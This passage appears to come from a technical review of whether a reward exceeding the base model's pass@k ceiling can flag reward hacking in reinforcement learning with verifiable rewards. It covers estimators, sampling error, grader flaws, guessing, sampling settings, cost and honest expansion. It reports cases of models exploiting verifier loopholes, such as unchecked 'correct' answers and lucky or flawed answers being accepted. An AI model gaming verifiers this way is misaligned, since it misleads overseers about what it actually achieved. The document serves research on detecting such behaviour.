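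The audit predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded answers that failed MBPP+ was 0.80. On the 77 training tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed MBPP+, against 2.1% on the other 173. But MBPP+, the stricter test suite, was itself unreliable. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed it and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong programs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as defective extra tests or invalid test inputs.

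### Tests of the rule and its nearest relatives

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have proposed or tested any of the three versions as a detector of reward hacking. Work on detection mostly examines what the model writes. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors that judge transcripts. The detectors in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are meant to find the training step at which hacking began, using the model's outputs, the grading criteria and in some cases the reward.

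*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a hacking model as one that had access to a loophole in training and earned more reward than a reference model trained on the same task without the loophole. This reference is better than a pass@k ceiling because it shows what honest training achieved. But it requires a second training run and a verifier without the loophole, and anyone who had such a verifier could train with it instead.

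A method related to version B tracks new passes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model as a verifier to mark which checklist criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions, while with a stronger verifier it stayed between 15% and 21%. New passes can include many false ones even under a good verifier, at least where the grading requires judgement.

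Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a rule that, like the ceiling check, starts from the base model's success rate. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always earns a reward b, because the verifier doesn't check it. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. Let p be the success rate of the base model's attempts to supply such an input. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average and answering "correct" earns b, so honest answers should persist through training when pr/b exceeds 1. For one of their coding models p was 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

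The rule was tested in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because the model's success rate improved during training. The results show that base-model success rates can predict hacking, but the rule uses the reward amounts and makes its prediction before training, so the results don't show that a reward above some pass@k value is suspicious.

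### The premises

Without a direct test, the case for the check rests on three premises:

1. The ceiling is a fair measure of what the base model can do on the training problems.
2. Honest training rarely exceeds the ceiling.
3. Hacking usually does exceed it.

Concluding that a flagged run involves hacking depends on these premises differently than concluding that an unflagged run is safe. The table assumes, for illustration, that one run in ten involves hacking, and shows how strongly a flag suggests hacking at different values of the two error rates.

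| Chance of a flag if the run hacks | Chance of a flag if the run is honest | Share of flagged runs that hack | Share of unflagged runs that hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |

If honest runs often exceed the ceiling, most flags are false alarms, but an unflagged run is still fairly safe. If hacking often stays below the ceiling, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of hacking only from 10% to 7.6%. An unfair measurement can cause either problem, because a ceiling set too low flags honest runs and one set too high misses hacking.

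All three versions need the premise about honest training. Versions A and B use only the deployed verifier's verdicts, which can't reveal hacking by themselves. Version C adds outside information about correctness, but only for the base model's answers, so when the trained model passes a problem on version C's list, the pass could still be a real solution.

The small gains in the per-problem counts support that premise for ordinary training runs. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on RLVR's hidden costs, list exceptions, including longer training and training that directly rewards solving a problem at least once in k attempts. The gains from these exceptions are hard to recover by sampling the base model more often.

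The premise about hacking has a theoretical problem. At the optimum that Li and colleagues start from, every accepted answer to a problem gains probability by the same factor, whether it is right or wrong, so the mix of right and wrong answers among the accepted ones stays the same as in the base model. Any wrong answer that earns reward after training could have earned it before, and if it appeared in the base model's k attempts, it already counts toward the ceiling under the deployed verifier.

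Their experiments suggest that real training departs from this optimum in both directions. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one designated wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the base model, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and averaged 16% when all 64 shared one. The ten repeat runs with a single shared wrong answer varied widely, with five ending below the starting share and one reaching 56%.

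## Measuring the base model's pass@k

Every run logs its training reward, but measuring the ceiling takes a separate experiment. This involves sampling the base model many times on every training problem, grading the answers and computing pass@k from the counts. Errors at any of these steps can make the ceiling too high, so the check misses reward hacking, or too low, so it flags runs without hacking.

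### From counts to an estimate

Suppose the base model makes n attempts at a problem and the verifier accepts c of them. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to use c/n as the success rate p in $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average. The curve of $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards, so a count below the expected value raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than a count equally far above it lowers that chance.

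Their own estimator works by counting subsets. Pick any k of the n attempts. These are k independent tries at the problem, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is the quantity wanted. The same holds for every other choice of k attempts, so the share of choices that contain only failures also equals $(1-p)^k$ on average. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k attempts from n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways to choose them from the n − c failures, which gives

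$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Take 256 attempts, three of them accepted, and k = 64. A choice of 64 attempts misses all three successes with probability

$$\frac{192}{256}\cdot\frac{191}{255}\cdot\frac{190}{254} \approx 0.42$$

so the estimate of pass@64 is 0.58. Putting 3/256 into the simple formula gives 0.53.

*CodeGen* (2022), which describes a family of code-writing models, warns that computing the estimator directly is numerically unstable. In this example the two binomial coefficients have about 60 digits each. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey of code generation, gives an equivalent product with only c factors, which is the calculation above:

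$$1 - \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if the verifier accepted any attempt and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, so their ceiling of 67.2% on the Omni-MATH training problems is the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The standard error from random sampling is at most about one point on these 2,000 problems, but could reach nine points on the 30 problems of AIME24.

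### What zero successes show

Version B and version C of the check depend on a list of never-solved problems, and a problem can get onto that list by bad luck. If the true success rate is p, all n attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate that zero successes leave plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of the table applies this to the Omni-MATH run, where the model attempted each problem about 230 times during training. It gives the chance that the model would produce at least one accepted answer during the run to a problem with success rate $p_{\max}$ if it never improved on that problem.

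| Attempts by the base model, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a pass in 230 further attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 93% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 7% |

Sixteen failed attempts reveal very little about a problem's success rate. Even after 256 failures, the rate could still be high enough that training would almost certainly find a correct answer. Most never-solved problems will have rates below the upper bound implied by the failures, but a large set contains some near it. If all 2,000 problems had a success rate of 1.2%, about 100 of them would still be unsolved after 256 attempts.

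Some problems stay unsolved even after thousands of samples. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed a public collection with 10,000 samples per problem. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 competitive programming problems.

### Drawing a second sample

A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. If the same model makes another 256 attempts, it has a 23% chance of solving the problem. If a trained model made those later attempts instead, solving the problem would look like a new ability.

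Suppose 300 of the training problems have this success rate. A first draw of 256 attempts per problem solves about 68 of them and misses about 232. A second draw solves about 52 of the 232 and misses about 52 of the 68. Comparing two draws from the same unchanged model therefore shows about 52 problems gained and 52 lost. Counting the gains from training requires a control, namely a second sample from the base model with as many attempts as the trained model had.

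The size of the effect follows from pass@k. A problem that fails n attempts and then passes within the next m is one that n + m attempts solve and the first n do not. Over N problems, the expected number of such passes is

$$N \times \left(\text{pass@}(n+m) - \text{pass@}n\right)$$

Anyone with 512 samples per problem can compute this control by subtracting the pass@256 estimate from the pass@512 estimate. The control is large where the pass@k curve is still climbing, so it matters most for hard training sets. However, it predicts only a total. If a trained model passes 60 listed problems and the control passes 52, the model has eight more passes than luck would give on average, but the two counts don't identify which eight.

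*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of problems that open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The first step in its instructions is to sample the base model again, which should give a pass@1024 close to zero. Selection doesn't guarantee this, because a model can fail a problem 1,024 times by chance. If it solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of the first 1,024 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 1,024.

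### Extending the curve beyond the samples

The estimator works only for k up to n, the number of samples drawn per problem. If a long run makes thousands of attempts at each problem, measuring the base model at that k takes a lot of compute, which makes it tempting to draw a few dozen samples and extrapolate the curve to larger k.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which released the 10,000-sample collection, found that an exponentiated power law fits the pass@k curve for most tasks and models, with exceptions such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal mathematics problems. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, if the success rates across a set of problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ once k is large. The parameter α describes how thinly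 the success rates are spread near zero.

Small differences in α affect the estimated ceiling. On the Omni-MATH training problems, 32.8% remained unsolved after 256 attempts. If the power law already held at 256 attempts with α = 0.5, quadrupling the attempts would halve that share and put pass@1024 at about 84%. With α = 0.25, pass@1024 would be about 77%.

The usual way to find the exponent is to plot pass@k on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with this method. The estimates at different k come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the fit weights them equally even though some are noisier than others. Power laws also tend to hold only at large k. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that fades quickly and a small one that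 fades slowly, a small sample shows only the first term, so the line is fitted to that term alone.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They always sample next from the hardest-looking problem with the fewest attempts so far, because distinguishing a problem with a 25% success rate from one with a 75% rate barely improves a forecast at large k. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts came much closer than those of the older methods to the pass@k values they measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

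That success depends on the beta distribution being about right, which the data can't confirm. Singh and Singh prove that n samples per problem don't in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited problems. They construct one set of problems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another whose rates take only a few separate values. With 64 samples per problem, the number of correct samples has exactly the same distribution in both sets. Yet as k grows, the unsolved share falls slowly in the first set, as 1/(k + 1), and eventually exponentially in the second. Adding problems makes the measured distribution more precise, but finding out what happens at larger k requires more samples per problem.

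On four real combinations of model and problem set, 16 samples per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to 2,612, with the most uncertainty for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on MATH. With 64 samples, the uncertainty on MATH fell to about 3%. On GSM8K it practically vanished, because a single problem with a success rate of 13 in 10,000 accounted for nearly all the failure.

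An estimate of the remaining failure can be off by a large factor while the error in the ceiling stays small. Under one treatment of the GSM8K data, the beta method understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85, but that failure was only about 0.2% of the problems. On a hard training set, the error can also be large in percentage points. Singh and Singh give a bound that uses only q, the share of problems with no success in n attempts. For k above n, and leaving aside sampling error in q, the share still unsolved after k attempts lies between $q^{k/n}$ and q. It reaches the lower end if all problems are equally hard, and the upper end if the unsolved ones are impossible. For Omni-MATH, q is 0.328 at n = 256, so at 1,024 attempts the unsolved share could be anywhere from 1.2% to 32.8%, which puts the ceiling between 67% and 99%.

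The full counts would narrow that range, and fitting a curve would narrow it further by adding assumptions. But if a reward above the ceiling serves as a warning, the ceiling should be measured directly from samples, with k no larger than n.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics verifier usually compares only the final answer with a key, so a guess can pass. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one of 16 random guesses would be right 99% of the time.

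Guessing can raise the ceiling without reflecting any ability to solve the problems. Suppose the base model can't solve 656 of 2,000 problems, and their answers are all integers between 0 and 999. Uniform guessing would get about 148 of them right within 256 attempts, adding 7 percentage points to the ceiling, and about 420 within 1,024 attempts, adding 21. A hacking run could gain that much extra reward before version A flagged it, and version B would drop those problems from its list.

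Real models don't guess uniformly, so Yue and colleagues tested which problems could be guessed. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME24 problems without any reasoning and sampled it repeatedly. They removed problems that it got right only occasionally, in fewer than about 5% of tries, and kept those it got right often because they judged these easy enough to solve properly. On the 18 of 30 problems that remained, the base model still caught up with the trained one as k grew.

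Their hand check of the hardest solved problems also covered the trained model, which did slightly worse than the base model. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME24. So luck doesn't seem to have favoured the base model. But both the filter and the hand check have gaps. The filter catches a guessable problem only if a guess happens to be right during filtering, and 1,024 uniform guesses would miss the answer 36% of the time. The hand check covers only a few problems from one 7-billion-parameter model.

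Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter count. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but replaces c with the number of attempts that have both a correct answer and a valid chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution three times, and the researchers reported results for solutions that passed all three judgements, most of them, or at least one.

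The stricter count removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, an AIME24 problem about a rhombus whose vertices lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square. It then contradicted the problem by placing the intersection of the diagonals somewhere other than the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

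Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When they checked only final answers, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had also found. When they also required valid reasoning, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. They concluded that RLVR extends what a model can solve, and that the claim that it only sharpens existing abilities rests partly on counting lucky answers as ability.

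Their other results are less favourable to that conclusion. The lead was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model solved most problems properly given enough attempts, and there was no lead on Minerva. For a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, RLVR on mathematics brought no clear gain at large k, even by the stricter count. On competitive programming, however, where a guess rarely passes the tests and no judge is needed, models trained with RLVR from the same distilled model kept a lead up to 1,024 attempts.

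The judge's errors could distort the comparison in either direction. When the base model makes many attempts, a few wrong approvals can inflate its pass@k. If the judge approved 1% of flawed solutions and the base model wrote 100 flawed solutions with the right answer, at least one would be approved 63% of the time. Requiring three approvals helps only to the extent that the judge's errors are independent, and one model reading the same text three times is likely to repeat some of them. The judge could also reject terse but correct solutions, because its prompt lists missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. Wen and colleagues read many of the disputed cases themselves and agreed with the judge on the critical errors, so a wholesale mistake is unlikely. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few verdicts can move the curve.

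A CoT-Pass@K ceiling should be compared with a reward that also checks reasoning. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and found that, after about 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time. For the typical question, however, only about 70% of the correct answers came with valid reasoning. If the reward ignores reasoning, the amount by which it exceeds the ceiling would include correct answers with flawed reasoning as well as any new ability.

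### Correct answers that the grader rejects

Verifiers also reject some correct answers, which lowers the measured ceiling. Grading the base model and the model in training with the same verifier doesn't remove this error, because training teaches the model what the verifier accepts. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts but writes the answer in an acceptable form in only 1% of those. Its measured success rate is 0.2%, and there is a 60% chance that the problem will look unsolved after 256 attempts. A few training steps that fix the formatting would raise the measured rate to 20%.

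Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven such errors by studying solutions from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. They then checked eight widely used grading tools for each error.

| What the model does | Example | How the grader errs | Tools affected (fully + partly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives several valid answers | "5 or 13" | Reads only one of them | 5 + 3 |
| Reaches the answer late | 50, then 100, then 150 (correct) | Takes an intermediate value | 2 + 4 |
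| Gives the right answer early | 42 (correct), later 84 | Takes the later value | 5 + 0 |
| Corrects itself | 20, then 25 (correct) | Keeps the first value | 4 + 0 |
| Reorders a set | 5, 3, 4 for 3, 4, 5 | Insists on the order | 7 + 0 |
| Omits an expected phrase | A boxed 4 without "Answer:" | Finds no answer | 2 + 0 |
| Names only the option | "C" for "C) 1000" | Wants the full text | 8 + 0 |

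VeRL, the training framework Yue and colleagues used for the Omni-MATH experiment, is in its listed form fully vulnerable to four of the seven and partly vulnerable to a fifth. How much this affected their ceiling depends on their grading rule and how many answers had these forms.

A more forgiving grader isn't always better. Accepting any correct boxed answer, wherever it appears, would fix the case where the right answer comes early, but it would also reward a model for boxing ten candidates when only one is right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided some of these cases by keeping only problems with whole-number answers and dropping multiple-choice questions.

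They also tested the answer keys. Two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, attempted each problem twice, and only problems where at least one model reproduced the key were kept. Without this step, problems with wrong keys would tend to end up on any list of never-solved problems, because correct solutions to them are marked wrong. Version B would then check these problems for passes, and a pass would mean that the model had matched a wrong answer.

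Code has its own form of the problem, such as the missing function names in MBPP's prompts that Fetanat had to supply.

### Prompt, length and temperature

The base model's score also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues use a prompt without worked examples, which matches the conditions under which the model earns reward in training. Adding examples would probably raise the ceiling, and it would also remove some of the easy gains that training makes by teaching the expected format.

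Small changes in evaluation setup can visibly shift scores, even for trained models. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on RLVR's hidden costs, re-ran published models with one grader and one set of sampling settings. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reported 46.7% on AIME24, scored 30.9%. Most other models moved by between one and eight points, some upwards. The researchers estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone move scores by three to five points in either direction on the two AIME sets, and they found that changing the prompt template shifts scores by several points. They ask for whole pass@k curves, with at least three seeds and the same sampling settings for the base and trained models. By that standard, a reward two points above a ceiling measured with one seed and one prompt on a small problem set means very little.

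An answer that reaches the token limit usually fails, so a short limit lowers the ceiling, especially for models that write long solutions. Yue and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens in their training runs and 16,384 in their measurements. Mayilvahanan and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens but the first OLMo model only 2,048.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict. Yue and colleagues measured at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 used in training, because the base model's output becomes incoherent and its scores fall at temperatures above 1.0. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.6, probabilities of 90% and 10% become about 97.5% and 2.5%.

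A solution that takes the likelier option at each of twenty such points appears in 12% of attempts at temperature 1.0 and in 60% at 0.6. A solution that needs the unlikely option twice appears in 1% of attempts at 1.0 and in about 0.06% at 0.6. In 256 attempts, the base model would find the second solution 92% of the time at the training temperature of 1.0, but only 15% at the measuring temperature of 0.6. Measuring at a low temperature therefore raises the score on problems the model already handles, but misses some of the rare solutions that the ceiling is meant to count.

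Yue et al. and Mayilvahanan et al. also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 95%. In this example, the likelier option has a probability of 97.5% after the temperature adjustment, so the sampler drops the other one, and no number of attempts will find the second solution. Training at temperature 1.0 without this cut-off would find it once in a hundred tries, and version B would flag the result.

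The simplest remedy is to sample the base model exactly as training does, with the same prompt, token limit, temperature, cut-off and verifier. This setup is easy to test because training starts from the base model, so the reward at the first step should match the measured pass@1 apart from sampling noise. If the two differ by much, some setting does not match. The never-solved problems are also worth sampling again under more favourable settings, because a problem that the base model solves under some reasonable settings is poor evidence of a new ability.

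Pass@k should also be measured on the training problems, because a ceiling measured on a familiar benchmark may not apply to a new training set. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it still produced the right answer 58% of the time. On the newer AIME 2025 problems, it never did. They took this as evidence that the older problems were in the model's training data. A model that remembers the answers will have a high pass@k on those problems, but that score can't be used as its ceiling on problems it has not seen.

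### Cost

The experiments behind MATH-Beyond took more than 20,000 hours on A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first ran one model 16 times on each of 34,515 problems. After further filtering, they ran each of 21 models 1,024 times on each of the 184 remaining problems. The two stages produced about 4.5 million answers. If the other analyses took little time, each answer took roughly 16 seconds of GPU time.

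The Omni-MATH ceiling needed 256 answers to each of 2,000 problems, or 512,000 in total, while the 450 steps of GRPO generated about 461,000 rollouts. A ceiling with k near the number of training attempts therefore takes about as much sampling as the training run, but doesn't require updating the model. At 16 seconds per answer, the sampling would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, and probably fewer if the answers are shorter than those of MATH-Beyond's reasoning models. A ceiling at 1,024 attempts would need four times as many GPU-hours.

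At k = n, the estimate depends only on whether the verifier accepted any answer, so sampling can stop at the first accepted one. This saves at most two thirds of the sampling, because the 656 never-solved problems still need all 256 attempts, or about 168,000 answers in total. Stopping early also leaves different numbers of attempts for different problems, so the fixed-n estimator no longer applies for smaller k. Version A needs only an average, so it can use a random subset of the problems. With 200 of the 2,000 problems, the ceiling would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. The second-draw control has to cover only the never-solved problems, and matching the 230 training attempts on those 656 takes about 151,000 more answers.

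## When honest training passes the ceiling

Honest training can exceed even a carefully measured ceiling. The base model's success rate is never exactly zero on a problem that has an acceptable answer, and training could in principle raise it to almost 100%. Whether honest training stays under the ceiling depends on how much the model would have to change and how likely a run is to come across an acceptable answer.

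### The cost of making a rare solution common

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far training has moved a model and the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. For one problem, it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from p to q. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by q/p and that of every rejected answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Averaging the logarithms gives a lower bound on the cost:

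$$\text{KL} \ge q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

| Base model's success rate | Cost of reaching 50% (nats) | Cost of reaching 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 256 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

Making a rarer solution certain requires more KL divergence from the base model, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is about 4,000 times rarer than one that appears once in 256, but making it certain takes only two and a half times as much divergence. For the one-in-256 solution, the divergence is 5.5 nats, or 0.0055 nats per token over an answer of 1,000 tokens. On average, the trained model would make each of its tokens about half a percent more likely than the base model does.

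Only a strong KL penalty would prevent honest training from passing the ceiling. Raising the success rate from 1 in 256 to certainty increases the penalized reward for any penalty strength β below about 0.18.

### How training comes across a rare solution

The larger obstacle is discovery, because an update can reinforce an accepted answer only after the model has produced one. Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH run gave each problem about 230 rollouts over 450 steps. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one accepted rollout during the run is $1 - 0.999^{230}$, or about 21%. The chance is 90% for a problem it solves once in 100 attempts, and about 2% for one it solves once in 10,000.

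One accepted rollout is rarely enough for a model to learn to solve a problem. In that run, the model saw the same problem again only after about 16 steps. Even if the first success had raised the success rate tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the next group of eight rollouts would have contained an accepted one only 8% of the time.

These figures suggest how k should relate to the training budget. Let R be the number of rollouts that the run gives each problem. Version B raises a false alarm by luck if the base model fails a problem k times and the run then solves it, although nothing about the model has changed. The probability is

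$$(1-p)^k\left(1-(1-p)^R\right)$$

With k equal to R, this probability reaches 25% at the worst value of p. With k four times R it never exceeds about 8%, and with k ten times R it never exceeds about 3.5%. For the Omni-MATH run, those larger values of k are 920 and 2,300 attempts per problem. Version A uses an average, and a larger k raises its ceiling and leaves more room for hacking, so k near R is still sensible there. For a list of never-solved problems, k should be several times R.

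A ceiling also becomes outdated as a run gets longer. If the Omni-MATH run had continued for 4,500 steps, each problem would have received about 2,300 rollouts, and the chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 solution would have been 90%.

### Learning from other problems

These calculations hold p fixed, but training on one problem can change the success rate on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse this with a simplified model in which an answer consists of a strategy z followed by its execution. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities of choosing a strategy before and after training, then for a new problem x′

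$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

where the product runs over the training problems $x_i$, and $c_i$ measures how much each one resembles the new problem.

Suppose the new problem needs a strategy that the base model uses in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and that the strategy it uses in the rest always fails. On each of ten training problems with $c_i$ = 0.3, training has raised the useful strategy's share of attempts from one third to two thirds and lowered the other's from two thirds to one third. Each training problem multiplies the odds of the useful strategy on the new problem by $4^{0.3}$, so the ten together multiply them by 64. The model now uses the useful strategy in about 6% of attempts at the new problem, although it has never been trained on that problem. A group of eight rollouts would then contain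 a success 39% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two models larger than those in most earlier comparisons, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems with only about 34 rollouts per problem. In mathematics, they mostly saw the familiar pattern of higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. On BoxNet, a puzzle from Reasoning Gym that the base model rarely solves, the mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. At least 17% of the puzzles therefore moved from unsolved to solved. Version A would still not have raised a flag, because the trained model's pass@1 stayed far below the base model's pass@1024.

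They also had a language model identify the strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, though, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

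### Tasks with many steps

Honest training can exceed the ceiling most easily when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose the base model gets each step right half the time and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It then completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so with 256 attempts at each task it would solve about one in 4,000. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes 36% of these tasks on its first attempt.

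| Steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 99.97% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 63% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 36% |

The base model's pass@256 drops sharply as tasks grow from five to ten steps, while the trained model's success rate declines gradually. From eight steps on, honest training exceeds the ceiling. Getting all 20 steps right every time requires a KL divergence of 13.9 nats from the base model, but only 0.69 nats per step.

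Whether a run passes the ceiling depends on the training tasks. If all 2,000 problems in a run like Omni-MATH's had 20 steps and the verifier rewarded only complete success, the expected number of accepted rollouts would be 0.4 out of 461,000, and the model would learn nothing. If the training set also includes five-step tasks, a group of eight rollouts on one of them contains a success 22% of the time. The model can then improve its steps on the shorter tasks and apply that improvement to the longer ones. The check is therefore most likely to go wrong when the training set mixes short and long tasks that need the same skills.

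### Never-solved problems in mathematics

MATH-Beyond, the benchmark of problems that open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, directly measures expansion. For each starting model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took the problems it had never solved and gave its trained version 1,024 attempts at each. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Trained model | Training | Never solved by the starting model | Solved after training | Share |
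|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, version 1 | RL | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, version 2 | RL | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

ProRL's developers trained its second version for longer than its first, and the extra training let it solve two more problems. Skywork-OR1, which solved the most problems of the RL models, was trained at a higher temperature and with a control that kept its output varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this let it explore more. The distilled models learned from a stronger model's long solutions, so their results show that small models can learn to solve these problems, but not that RL would find the solutions.

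The RL figures probably overstate the effect on training reward. A problem counts as solved if one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, but a single success at that rate adds almost nothing to pass@1. The rates also include problems that the unchanged starting model would have solved if sampled again. The researchers repaired common grading errors and checked the answer keys, but they counted correct final answers without judging the reasoning, so lucky guesses and flawed solutions can count as solved. For ordinary RL, the 5% to 21% in the table is better read as an upper range for honest expansion on hard mathematics.

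Two small experiments point towards even less expansion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with its single most likely answer and right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. With so few problems, up to about 10% of such repaired problems could still be out of the base model's reach at 64 samples, and GSM8K is easy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after RL and concludes that the method solves essentially no problems the base model couldn't. The test had 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem, which is too little to support that conclusion.

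Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found more expansion in an ordinary run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes with eight rollouts per problem, or 160 in total. Early in training, what they call a "non-trivial fraction" of the problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

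The researchers attribute the losses to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. A success rate of one in eight rollouts already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further updates on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but they continue to narrow the model's range of answers. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO's comparison within a group, eight failures would give no signal. The paper's verifier gives a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, though, so without that comparison, eight failures can still push the model away from answers it has already tried.

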